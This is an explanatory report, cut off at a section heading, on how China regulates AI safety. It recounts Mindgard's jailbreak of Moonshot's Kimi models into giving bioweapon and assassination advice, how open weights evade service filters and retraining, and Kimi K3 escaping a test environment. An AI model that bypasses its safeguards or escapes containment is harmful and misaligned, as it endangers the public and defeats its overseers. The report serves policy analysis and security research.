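# China's oversight of AI safety after the Kimi jailbreak of 2026

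## The Kimi jailbreak and the question it raised about China

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, develops the Kimi AI models and runs a chat assistant of the same name. In July 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, got two of these models to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The BBC reported the findings on 29 September, and Moonshot said that it was reviewing the matter internally. China has had binding rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022 and for public chatbots since 2023, so the case raised the question of how Beijing oversees AI safety and whether any of its rules would have caught a failure like this one.

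Neither model was obscure. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* places it just behind the top closed models of its time and describes how it can run hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) on a single job. The other model, K3 Swarm, belongs to the Kimi K3 generation, and its name suggests a version for running many agents at once. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

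### Mindgard's findings and Moonshot's reply

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, followed up a week later, and published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it for comment that month. This chronology comes from *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), the news site bdnews24's summary of the BBC's report.

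Once their safeguards were bypassed, the models went beyond the researchers' questions. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that a compromised Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious". Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers behind the model and connect from there to the internet, which could allow them to launch cyberattacks from the service. The press accounts describe no such attack.

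Moonshot told the BBC that it was open to outside scrutiny and was already talking to Mindgard. The company had also emailed the firm, citing a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

*פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* (וולמן, 2026), a separate account on the Israeli site ynet, reports that Mindgard's researchers work out of Lancaster University and that the computers at risk in the second finding were Moonshot's own. Moonshot did not reject the findings. The article also reports that Moonshot criticised Mindgard's decision to publish, a detail that is missing from the bdnews24 summary and deserves some caution. Garraghan defended the decision by saying that Moonshot had known since 27 July and that Mindgard had withheld the key details of how it got the models to ignore their limits.

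Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, also told the BBC that international regulation was unlikely to keep pace with AI. He and Garraghan both called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse the technology. This depends on someone noticing the misuse, but often nobody is in a position to notice when Kimi is misused.

The jailbreak differs from an incident in August, when Kimi K3 got out of the closed environment in which it was taking a cybersecurity test. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reported that the model did not try to hack into anything once it was out, though the answers to its test were freely available on the internet. The worry in August was the model's own conduct, whereas Mindgard's case involved people deliberately getting the models to exceed their limits.

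### What the findings leave open

The reports show that two of Moonshot's current models gave advice that the company had meant them to withhold. Moonshot's reply supports this, because the company did not deny the finding and probably would have if it had grounds to. The reports do not show how dangerous the advice was.

Neither account mentions a biologist or weapons specialist checking the answers. Language models can produce fluent instructions that would fail in a laboratory, and a security tester is not well placed to recognize them. The accounts also don't compare Kimi's answers with what a novice could find in textbooks or with a search engine. Specialists call the extra help a model gives beyond such sources uplift. Measuring it requires a study in which experts grade the answers, or one that compares novices who use the model with novices who don't. A model that only repeats public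 material has still failed to follow its developer's rules, but it adds little to the threat.

Mindgard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI security testing and publicizing a striking failure in a famous model advertises that service. This is a reason to give more weight to the result itself than to Garraghan's description of a jailbroken Kimi as "inventive and creative". It does not make the finding false, and Moonshot has had every chance to dispute it.

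Moonshot's defence is weaker than it sounds, because a model with a high refusal rate can still be jailbroken. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one answer. Real attackers do better, because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. The press accounts also do not include Moonshot's refusal rate or specify whether the company's testers asked their questions plainly or tried, as Mindgard did, to break the model's resistance.

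The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards failed, but poor evidence of how much harm could have followed. Evidence of the failure is enough for judging a system of oversight. Help with biological weapons is an example of what specialists call catastrophic misuse, the use of AI to cause mass harm. A regulator who cares about that risk would want to know that a model's refusals can be bypassed, even before learning exactly how good its answers are.

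### Refusals, filters and open weights

A jailbreak is a set of inputs that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The attacker types into the same text box as any other user and looks for wording, or a sequence of messages, that the model's training did not prepare it to refuse.

A jailbreak has to defeat safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful output. Developers put safeguards in both the model and the service around it. During training, they reward the model for declining certain requests, which adjusts its parameters, or weights, so that it tends to refuse them. The company can also run a service filter, a separate program on its servers that checks questions and draft answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The filter can catch a bad answer after the trained refusal has failed, and the company can change it in an afternoon without retraining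 the model.

Filters can fail too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, claims that a "risk control system" of this kind has dealt with jailbreaks. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, jailbroke the model in about five minutes on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. In Kimi's case, the second weakness concerned Moonshot's own computers, so Mindgard presumably examined at least K2.6 on the hosted service. If Mindgard also asked its questions about weapons there, any filter Moonshot had on the service failed to block the answers.

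Kimi is also an open-weight model. Moonshot publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. A downloaded copy includes the model's trained refusals but not the filters that run on Moonshot's servers.

This limits what a company can do about a reported fault. On its hosted service, Moonshot can tighten the filter, close abusers' accounts, or replace the model with a retrained version, and every user then gets the repaired system. None of these steps changes copies that people have already saved, which will keep working with the fault that Mindgard found. The owner of a copy can also train it further to weaken or remove its refusals, so that it answers harmful requests without a jailbreak.

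The British and American government institutes that evaluated Kimi K3 noted that Moonshot planned to release its weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard sent its first email. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that the weights were released as promised, and those of K2.6 were already public. Even an immediate reply from Moonshot would have come too late for the copies of K2.6, and probably for those of K3. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3, which may allow the company to sue a user who breaks its terms but does not disable anyone's copy.

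Running Kimi elsewhere is also fairly common. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains how open weights turn this shortage into an advantage, since other companies can supply the computing power. Each of these companies decides which filters to run, if any. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-source model deployments over 293 days. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* relays their warning that criminals can easily take over machines running such models outside the guardrails of the big platforms.

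Shortly before the Kimi story, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, said it had identified and disrupted attempts to use one of its models in support of biological weapons development. Closed models therefore attract this kind of misuse too, but Anthropic could see the attempts and stop them because they passed through its service. Moonshot cannot see what users do when they run Kimi privately. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an explainer from early October, opened with the misuse of Claude before turning to the open models that China has embraced.

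Open weights have serious defenders beyond the companies that profit from them. Before Kimi K3 existed, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) credited them with bringing less wealthy actors into AI research, weakening the hold of a few large developers, and letting people use a model without giving their data to a third party. NTIA's *Public Safety* also describes how they might raise the risk of biological and other weapons, because they put a capable model within reach of people who could neither build one nor jailbreak a closed one, and because both the original and altered versions spread easily. Sirisha Rambhatla's team tested leading open-weight models and found major security weaknesses. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Rambhatla says that these models are often not far behind the best closed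 ones, and that the consequences of removing their safety features grow as the models become more powerful.

### Where Beijing comes in

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator of online content and AI services. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a powerful body directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, and examines standards the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. By its account, the standards largely write the Party's existing control of information into the rules for AI. If this is right, a model could meet the regulator's requirements on political content and still give dangerous information about pathogens to a user who presses for it.

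Before Mindgard wrote to Moonshot, the same group had tested DeepSeek and asked why China, "a country so fixated on AI regulation", trailed the United States, which has hardly any, on something as basic as resisting jailbreaks. The question deserved stronger evidence. The group compared the five minutes it had spent on DeepSeek with the seven hours that some models had withstood in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but those tests covered other models, and seven hours was the upper end of the range. Still, Kimi was a second and more alarming example.

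Part of the answer may lie in what the Chinese state wants from its AI industry. The Wire China reported that the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping used a speech in Shanghai to call for the promotion of open-source AI, describing the chance to do so as "rare" and "historic", though he also warned about the technology's advance. Another part may be the state's confidence in its own powers. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which appeared the day before the BBC's report, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Beijing could use those powers against a service on Chinese servers, but not against a copy of Kimi on a computer in another country.

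Regulators also face a problem of scale. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. No regulator could easily attack each of them as patiently as Mindgard attacked two.

Whether a given rule would have caught the Kimi failure comes down to four things:

- whom it binds, since a duty on the operator of a chatbot may not touch a developer who only publishes weights;
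- which risk it covers, because a test for banned political speech will not turn up advice on weapons;
- at what moment it applies, which for open weights has to be before publication;
- who checks, the company itself or somebody with no stake in the result.

The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how a serious check can still fall short. UK AISI and CAISI, which had no stake in Moonshot, did the work for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the model's weights were released. The testing was demanding. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the assessment covered hacking, not biology, and neither institute had the power to make a company in Beijing delay a release.

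Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) comes closer to what the case called for. It proposes that the United States test all AI models, before and after deployment, for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, and says access to the American market could depend on the result. Such testing would have caught Kimi's vulnerability only if the testers had tried to break the model's refusals, because Moonshot's own tests had already found a high refusal rate.

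## Registering algorithms and labelling synthetic content, 2022 to 2026

China has no single law on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists a series of separate rules instead. The two oldest cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Both grew out of a worry about what people see online. A personalised feed could push aside the top stories that officials had chosen, and a deepfake could pass for real footage, according to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Chatbots hardly figured in the debate. The CAC and its partner ministries issued the second rule in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

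### Recommendation algorithms

The algorithm provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, and it coordinates the work of all four. The provisions, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, bind anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide online information services in mainland China. The term covers personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, systems that assign jobs to couriers, and algorithms that generate or synthesise content.

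Many of the duties concern how platforms treat people. Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and shops may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Other duties are political, such as spreading "positive energy". The Carnegie Endowment credits the provisions with pushing platforms to add the off switch, but considers "positive energy" too vague to enforce.

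A provider must register its algorithm with the regulator, a step called filing (*beian* in Chinese), if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", that is, if it can shape what the public thinks or move people to act together. The provisions define neither phrase, so officials have considerable room to interpret them. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says that every company that uses a recommendation algorithm to serve users must file, although the article it relies on is narrower.

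The company submits:

- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it is used;
- the type of algorithm;
- a report in which the company assesses its own algorithm;
- the description of the algorithm that it intends to make public.

Guangzhou also asks for a letter of commitment and an account of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security. Companies must file within ten working days of starting the service, so people may already be using an algorithm when the regulator learns of it. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it issues a number that the company must display on its site or app. Incomplete papers are the only ground for refusal in the provisions.

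The same services must undergo a security assessment, a set of tests and documents prescribed by separate state rules. Regulators can also assess an algorithm themselves, set a deadline for fixing faults, and require the company to supply records, data and technical help. A company that breaks the filing rules first gets a warning. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, regulators suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars. The suspension would affect a large platform more than such a small fine would.

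### Deep synthesis

Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean creating or altering content with deep learning and similar techniques. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, include "question-and-answer dialogues" in the definition, so they cover chatbots such as Kimi. The term is therefore broader than "deepfakes", a common translation. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, seven months before China had a rule written specifically for generative AI.

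The deep synthesis provisions bind more parties than the algorithm provisions do. They cover the company that runs a service, its "technical supporters", its users and the app stores that carry it. The trigger for filing is the same. According to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, providers file under the algorithm provisions, so filings under both sets of provisions go into one registry. Technical supporters follow the same procedure, so a developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot cannot leave the filing to that company.

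The provider must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish anything. It must review what users type in and what the system produces, by machine or by hand, and keep a database of features for recognising illegal and harmful material. When it finds such material, it must keep records, report to the authorities and act against the user, up to closing the account. Tools that generate faces or voices need a security assessment, as do tools whose output might affect national security or the country's image. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body.

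Regulators can inspect the service. If they find a serious security risk, they can require the provider to halt updates, new registrations or the service itself until it fixes the problem. App stores must also check for the filing and the security assessment, and remove apps that break the rules. In an early example, on 31 July 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, quotes the notice in which the store told developers to comply with the deep synthesis provisions.

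### The labelling rules, from prompt to upload

Both early rules mentioned labels in general terms. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, specify who must attach which labels. According to the CAC's announcement, reposted by zgm.cn, the labels are meant to alert viewers and let the authorities trace content to its source. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) accordingly distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the detailed requirements. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, describes the standard's authority as close to that of law.

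When a commercial AI service in China generates a video, it must put a notice such as "AI-generated" at an edge or corner of the opening frame. The notice must stay up for at least two seconds, and the height of its letters must be at least 5% of the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide. The service must also add a field named "AIGC" to the video's metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. This field records that AI made the video and gives the service provider's name or code and a number unique to the video. A digital watermark in the picture itself is optional.

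The video must keep its visible label when the user downloads it. If the user asks for a copy without the label, the service may supply one, provided its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception applies only to the visible label, so the metadata should still identify the video.

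At upload, the user must declare that AI made the video and apply the platform's label. The platform has to offer that function, and it must also check the file for itself:

- if the metadata identifies the video as synthetic, the platform adds a notice saying so;
- if the metadata is silent but the user declares AI content, the notice says that the video may be synthetic;
- if neither gives it away but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the video is suspected of being synthetic.

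The metadata has a code for each result (1, 2 and 3), and the platform adds its name and its own number. An investigator who later finds the flood video can see which company generated it and which platform spread it, and ask either for its records.

A determined forger can still evade much of the labelling system. The measures ban maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, but a person who films the screen with a phone gets a new file without the original metadata and can crop out the visible notice. Identifying the video as synthetic then depends on the platform's detector. The measures also require service providers to generate the labels, so someone who runs an open-weight video model at home has no provider to add them. The same weakness limits the service filters around Kimi.

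Regulators have since tightened labelling requirements. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, reports that the big short-video platforms began requiring creators to choose a label when they post on 14 June 2026. The notice has to appear within the first three seconds, and the platforms do not distribute videos that break the rule. Creators who hide the use of AI risk losing reach or their accounts. The commentary calls this a move from punishing people afterwards to blocking content beforehand. However, videos with false declarations still get through if detection fails. *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), from 香港中通社, reports that AI-made micro-dramas, short serials popular on Chinese phones, have needed a notice in every episode since 1 September 2026.

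### Enforcement in numbers

The CAC enforces these rules largely through campaigns. Local offices and platforms search for violations over a few months, and the regulator then publishes totals. One campaign began in April 2025, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). In February 2026, the CAC carried out a sweep against unlabelled content. It targeted fabricated stories, invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

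A larger campaign started on 30 April 2026 and was due to last four months. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, the distortion of classic literature and low-grade material that officials call "digital swill". Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. It names the harms as false information, violent or vulgar content, the impersonation of real people and violations of minors' rights.

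That total probably leaves out the campaign's first months. In early July, MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) already reported more than 6 million deleted posts. The campaign had two phases, so the September figures most likely cover the second.

| Announced | Action | Items removed | Accounts | AI products, sites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2025 campaign, first phase | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 |
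| February 2026 | Sweep against unlabelled content | over 543,000 | 13,421 | no figure |
| July 2026 | 2026 campaign, first phase | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| September 2026 | 2026 campaign, probably second phase | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 |

If the last two rows do not overlap, the 2026 campaign removed more than 11.6 million items. Shanghai alone contributed 1.74 million in about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). The CAC can therefore organise enforcement on a very large scale. But these totals are weak evidence of how well the rules work, because nobody knows how much illegal content the searchers missed, and a rise from one year to the next could reflect more misuse, more enforcement effort or looser counting.

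In June, Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, reported penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent stories about the armed forces. The regulator said the accounts had misled the public and damaged the military's image. In September, the CAC published the case of a Sichuan company whose mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, offered AI conversations and image generation. The regulator took the app offline. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, reports that it had no visible labels, metadata labels or labels on exported files, and no security assessment.

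The first phase of the 2026 campaign also went beyond content. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists missing filings for large models, weak security review, unsafe training data and data poisoning (planting corrupt material in training data). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek in connection with the results. The authorities also removed nine open-source datasets, so they consider downloadable material within their reach, at least while a Chinese site hosts it.

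### Dangerous knowledge in a private conversation

Most of these rules are irrelevant to what Mindgard found. Kimi's advice on biological weapons would have fully met the labelling measures if it had been marked as AI-generated. Traceability also helps little when the danger comes from one person reading an answer and never posting it.

On paper, the deep synthesis provisions reach further. They forbid anyone to use a service to produce information that the law prohibits or to endanger national security. They also require services to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, with no exception for private conversations. The provisions don't mention weapons or pathogens, but instructions for a biological attack would very likely count as prohibited. A chat service in China that gives such instructions to one user has therefore probably breached a legal duty, even if nobody else sees them.

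The duty might not have caught the failure. The provisions require the provider to review content but set no standard for how well the review must work, and they do not require the provider to attack its own model the way Mindgard did. If a jailbreak gets past the provider's filter, the provider has discovered nothing and has nothing to report. The security assessment does not solve this problem, because the provisions do not require it to cover weapons or jailbreaks, and the company may carry it out itself.

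The rule closest to Moonshot's conduct requires providers to offer the public a way to complain or report problems, publish time limits for replying, and deal with reports promptly. Moonshot left Mindgard's emails unanswered for weeks. An email from a foreign security firm may not count as a report under this rule, but a regulator who wanted to require prompt replies to such warnings could build on it. Under the algorithm provisions, any organisation can also complain directly to the CAC, and the authorities must handle the complaint in good time.

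None of this helps with downloaded copies. The official Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), limits the provisions to services provided within mainland China, so a company that runs Kimi K2.6 on servers in Europe for European customers does not have to conduct any review for the CAC. Moonshot might count as a technical supporter of a Chinese company that builds a service on its weights. The definition is loose enough to allow this, but it was plainly written for a supplier and its customer, and a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may not know who its customers are.

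### The registry and the inspectors

The early rules arguably mattered more for the institutions they created than for the harms they addressed, an argument the Carnegie Endowment makes most directly. It says the CAC used the two sets of provisions to build a compulsory registration system, which it later adapted for generative AI. It adds that CAC staff gained experience dealing with AI companies and learned which information was worth requesting and which interventions were technically possible.

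The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to file under the earlier algorithm provisions, according to Han Kun's analysis, so the measures did not need their own registry. The labelling measures require companies to include their labelling arrangements in the same filings and security assessments. By September 2026, local regulators were applying all these rules together. In the Sichuan case, they cited the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures and the rules on security assessment. In another case, HexCode reports, regulators warned a small company in Jiangsu for skipping the security assessment, even though it had trained no model and only passed users' questions to other companies' models.

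The weakness of this argument is that the inspectors' work has not taught them to judge a model's advice on pathogens or to get around its refusals. They have spent four years reading companies' self-assessments, checking metadata and looking for banned or deceptive content. Running a registry that accepts an algorithm when its paperwork is complete does not teach those skills either.

If the CAC had learned of Mindgard's findings in July, it could have used its existing powers to inspect Moonshot's service, demand technical help and records from the company, and have it suspend new registrations until the fault was fixed. It would have needed a reason to inspect the service and staff who could understand what they found.

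## Checks on chatbots before launch, 2023 to 2026

The algorithm and deep synthesis provisions specify what companies must register, label and remove, but they don't require companies to test a model's answers. China added this requirement in the rules it wrote for chatbots after ChatGPT. A company must question its own model before launch, and a standard specifies how many questions to ask, which answers count as wrong and how many wrong answers are allowed. Of the rules in force when Moonshot released Kimi K3, this one is probably the closest to what Mindgard did.

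### Which services need approval

The CAC and six other central government agencies, including the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send questions to a model. Moonshot is therefore a provider both when people chat with Kimi on its website and when another company's app uses Kimi in the background.

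These measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train a model of any capability, without filing anything under them.

Officials narrowed the measures considerably between draft and final text. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. Early Chinese models had learned from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so the requirement would have set their developers back by months. The final version applies the controls to the output a model gives the general public. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the Times that some influential technology companies have changed policies at the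 draft stage.

Providers may not generate content that endangers national security, advocates terrorism or promotes violence, and they may not endanger other people's physical or mental well-being. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the model (for example by training it further) and report to the authorities. Advice on biological weapons very likely counts as illegal content, as under the deep synthesis provisions. Moonshot therefore arguably had to act and report once it had read Mindgard's email of 27 July, at least for its service in China. The measures do not specify whether a warning from outside counts as a discovery.

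Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. This wording comes from the 2022 algorithm provisions, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. The practice is stricter for chatbots. China Media Project reports that a model must meet the CAC's standards and complete its filing before it can legally launch, so the filing works much like a licence.

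The measures set no fines of their own. Regulators punish violations under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

### Downloads and users abroad

The measures do not mention publishing a model's weights. They regulate services that generate content for the public, and a developer who posts weights online only supplies a file that other people use to generate content on their own computers. On the most natural reading, the measures therefore cover a developer's chatbot but not the publication of the model's weights. A regulator could argue otherwise by citing the definition of a provider, which covers services offered through programming interfaces "and other means",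 but that would be a stretch because the definition still requires a service.

A company that downloads Kimi and builds a public chatbot on it in China becomes a provider, with all the duties this brings. A technical document from February 2024, discussed below, instructed companies building on someone else's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one already filed with the regulator. For a time, developers who wanted Chinese customers for their weights therefore had a reason to file, though no duty to do so. The national standard that followed in 2025 does not repeat the instruction.

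Users abroad are mostly outside the measures too. A chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad is exempt, because the measures apply to services provided to the mainland public. If a chatbot is open to users both in the mainland and abroad, the measures cover it, but it is unclear whether they protect a user in Britain who receives a dangerous answer. If a foreign service reaches people in China and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

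The approval system could therefore have caught a fault in the version of Kimi that Moonshot runs for Chinese users. However, like the deep synthesis provisions, it does not apply to copies that others run privately or abroad.

### The list of risks and the training data

The measures do not specify how to assess a chatbot. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, supplied the details on 29 February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) called for companies to assess themselves against its provisions and submit the report when they filed. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned most of this document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The market regulator and the standards administration issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.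 The "T" marks it as recommended, unlike the mandatory standard on labelling. But it was written to support filing, so companies seeking approval have little reason to ignore it.

A company preparing a chatbot starts from a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", among them subversion, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods;
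- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy;
- two kinds of bad answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in services such as medicine and finance where mistakes are costly.

The company then checks its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it takes a random sample. It may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which refers mainly to the first 29 risks. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. It must also filter all the data before training.

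The standard requires two checks of the result. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be free of the 29 risks. Software then examines at least 10% of the data using keywords and classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), with a pass mark of 98%. The 2024 document set the same percentages but had companies sample the training data as a whole, so a company could have checked a lot of text and very few videos.

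These checks remove little dangerous biology from training data. A microbiology textbook contains none of the 29 risks, but a model could learn things from it that would help someone make a weapon. In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC published a non-binding framework. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

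### Three banks of questions

The company next writes its test questions. The standard calls for three collections, or banks, and the company draws a random sample from each.

| Bank | Minimum size | Subjects it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 questions | all 31 risks | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination | 300 | at least 95% refused |
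| Questions to answer | 500 questions | China's political system, history, culture and similar topics, plus gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The general bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. The bank of questions the chatbot should refuse needs 20 for each of its 17 risks. The company must update both at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly.

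The cap on refusals is meant to stop a chatbot from passing by declining to discuss China at all. It covers only the questions that the model is supposed to answer, although press reports have sometimes described it as a limit on refusing any question in the test. The model has to refuse nearly all the questions in a separate bank. A company therefore has to teach its model to tell an acceptable question about, say, Chinese history from an unacceptable one.

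The cap puts no such pressure on answers about science, because the list of subjects a model must discuss does not include biology or chemistry. A company's model could refuse every question about pathogens and still pass this part of the test, unless the company had added such questions to the bank itself. Chinese regulation allows Moonshot to be strict about biological weapons, but this test does not reward it for doing so.

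The pass marks in the table are the same in both versions, but the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% mark in the main text. It moves the refusal rates, which were part of the main requirements in 2024, to an appendix marked "for reference". The list of risks also went from a binding appendix to one for reference, though the main text still uses it to define a bad answer.

Some changes made the test broader. The question banks must now cover every language and type of content that the service offers, although no minimum applies to any one language. Companies must look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. A new section covers models that run on a phone or other device. The provider must include a security module that checks answers against a keyword library, and send out fixes when it finds a weakness. The drafters evidently considered models that leave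 the company's servers, but they assumed that the provider would stay in contact with the device, which is not the case when someone downloads Kimi's weights and runs them offline.

Other changes gave companies more freedom. The 2024 document told providers to take measures such as suspending the service for users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. This could have slowed an attacker who needed many attempts, if the software recognised them. Providers now set their own limit and announce it to users. The new text also omits an earlier ban on training with information that China blocks.

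In the 2024 version, a company could do the whole assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it did its own, three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The company judged each provision separately and could conclude that the requirements were only "partially met", as long as it explained the failures. The signatories are answerable for the report, but the company still writes the test questions, runs them on its own model and grades the answers.

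### Weapons and disguised requests

The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the risk that generative AI could be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It also urged caution about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. But these warnings were in the general provisions in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete every required test without asking its model about pathogens. The 2025 national standard dropped all of these warnings.

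A diligent company could still fit weapons into the standard's list of risks, since instructions for a biological attack might count as endangering national security, harming someone's health, or "other content prohibited by laws". The standard lets a company ask about weapons under these headings but does not require it. The bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse must cover 17 risks, and harm to health is not one of them.

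The New York Times report in The Star contrasts this with California's AI law, which requires companies to plan for the possibility that a system escapes human control or causes many deaths. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal duties to test before release. He said China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

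Disguised requests get only slightly more attention. Both versions of the standard require a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. This wording leaves out most jailbreaks, which disguise the request. The 2025 version also tells providers to monitor what users type for malicious input, including "adversarial attacks", a term broad enough to cover jailbreaks. The earlier version named only familiar attacks on websites and software. But an assessor checks this duty by reading the company's monitoring plans and logs, and nobody is required to test the model by attacking it.

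The standard could lead a company further by suggesting, as an example of good practice in training, that developers collect questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", train the model on them and test it again. A company could fill this collection with jailbreaks or with plain questions that its model gets wrong, and it would face the same pass marks either way.

### How many wrong answers still pass

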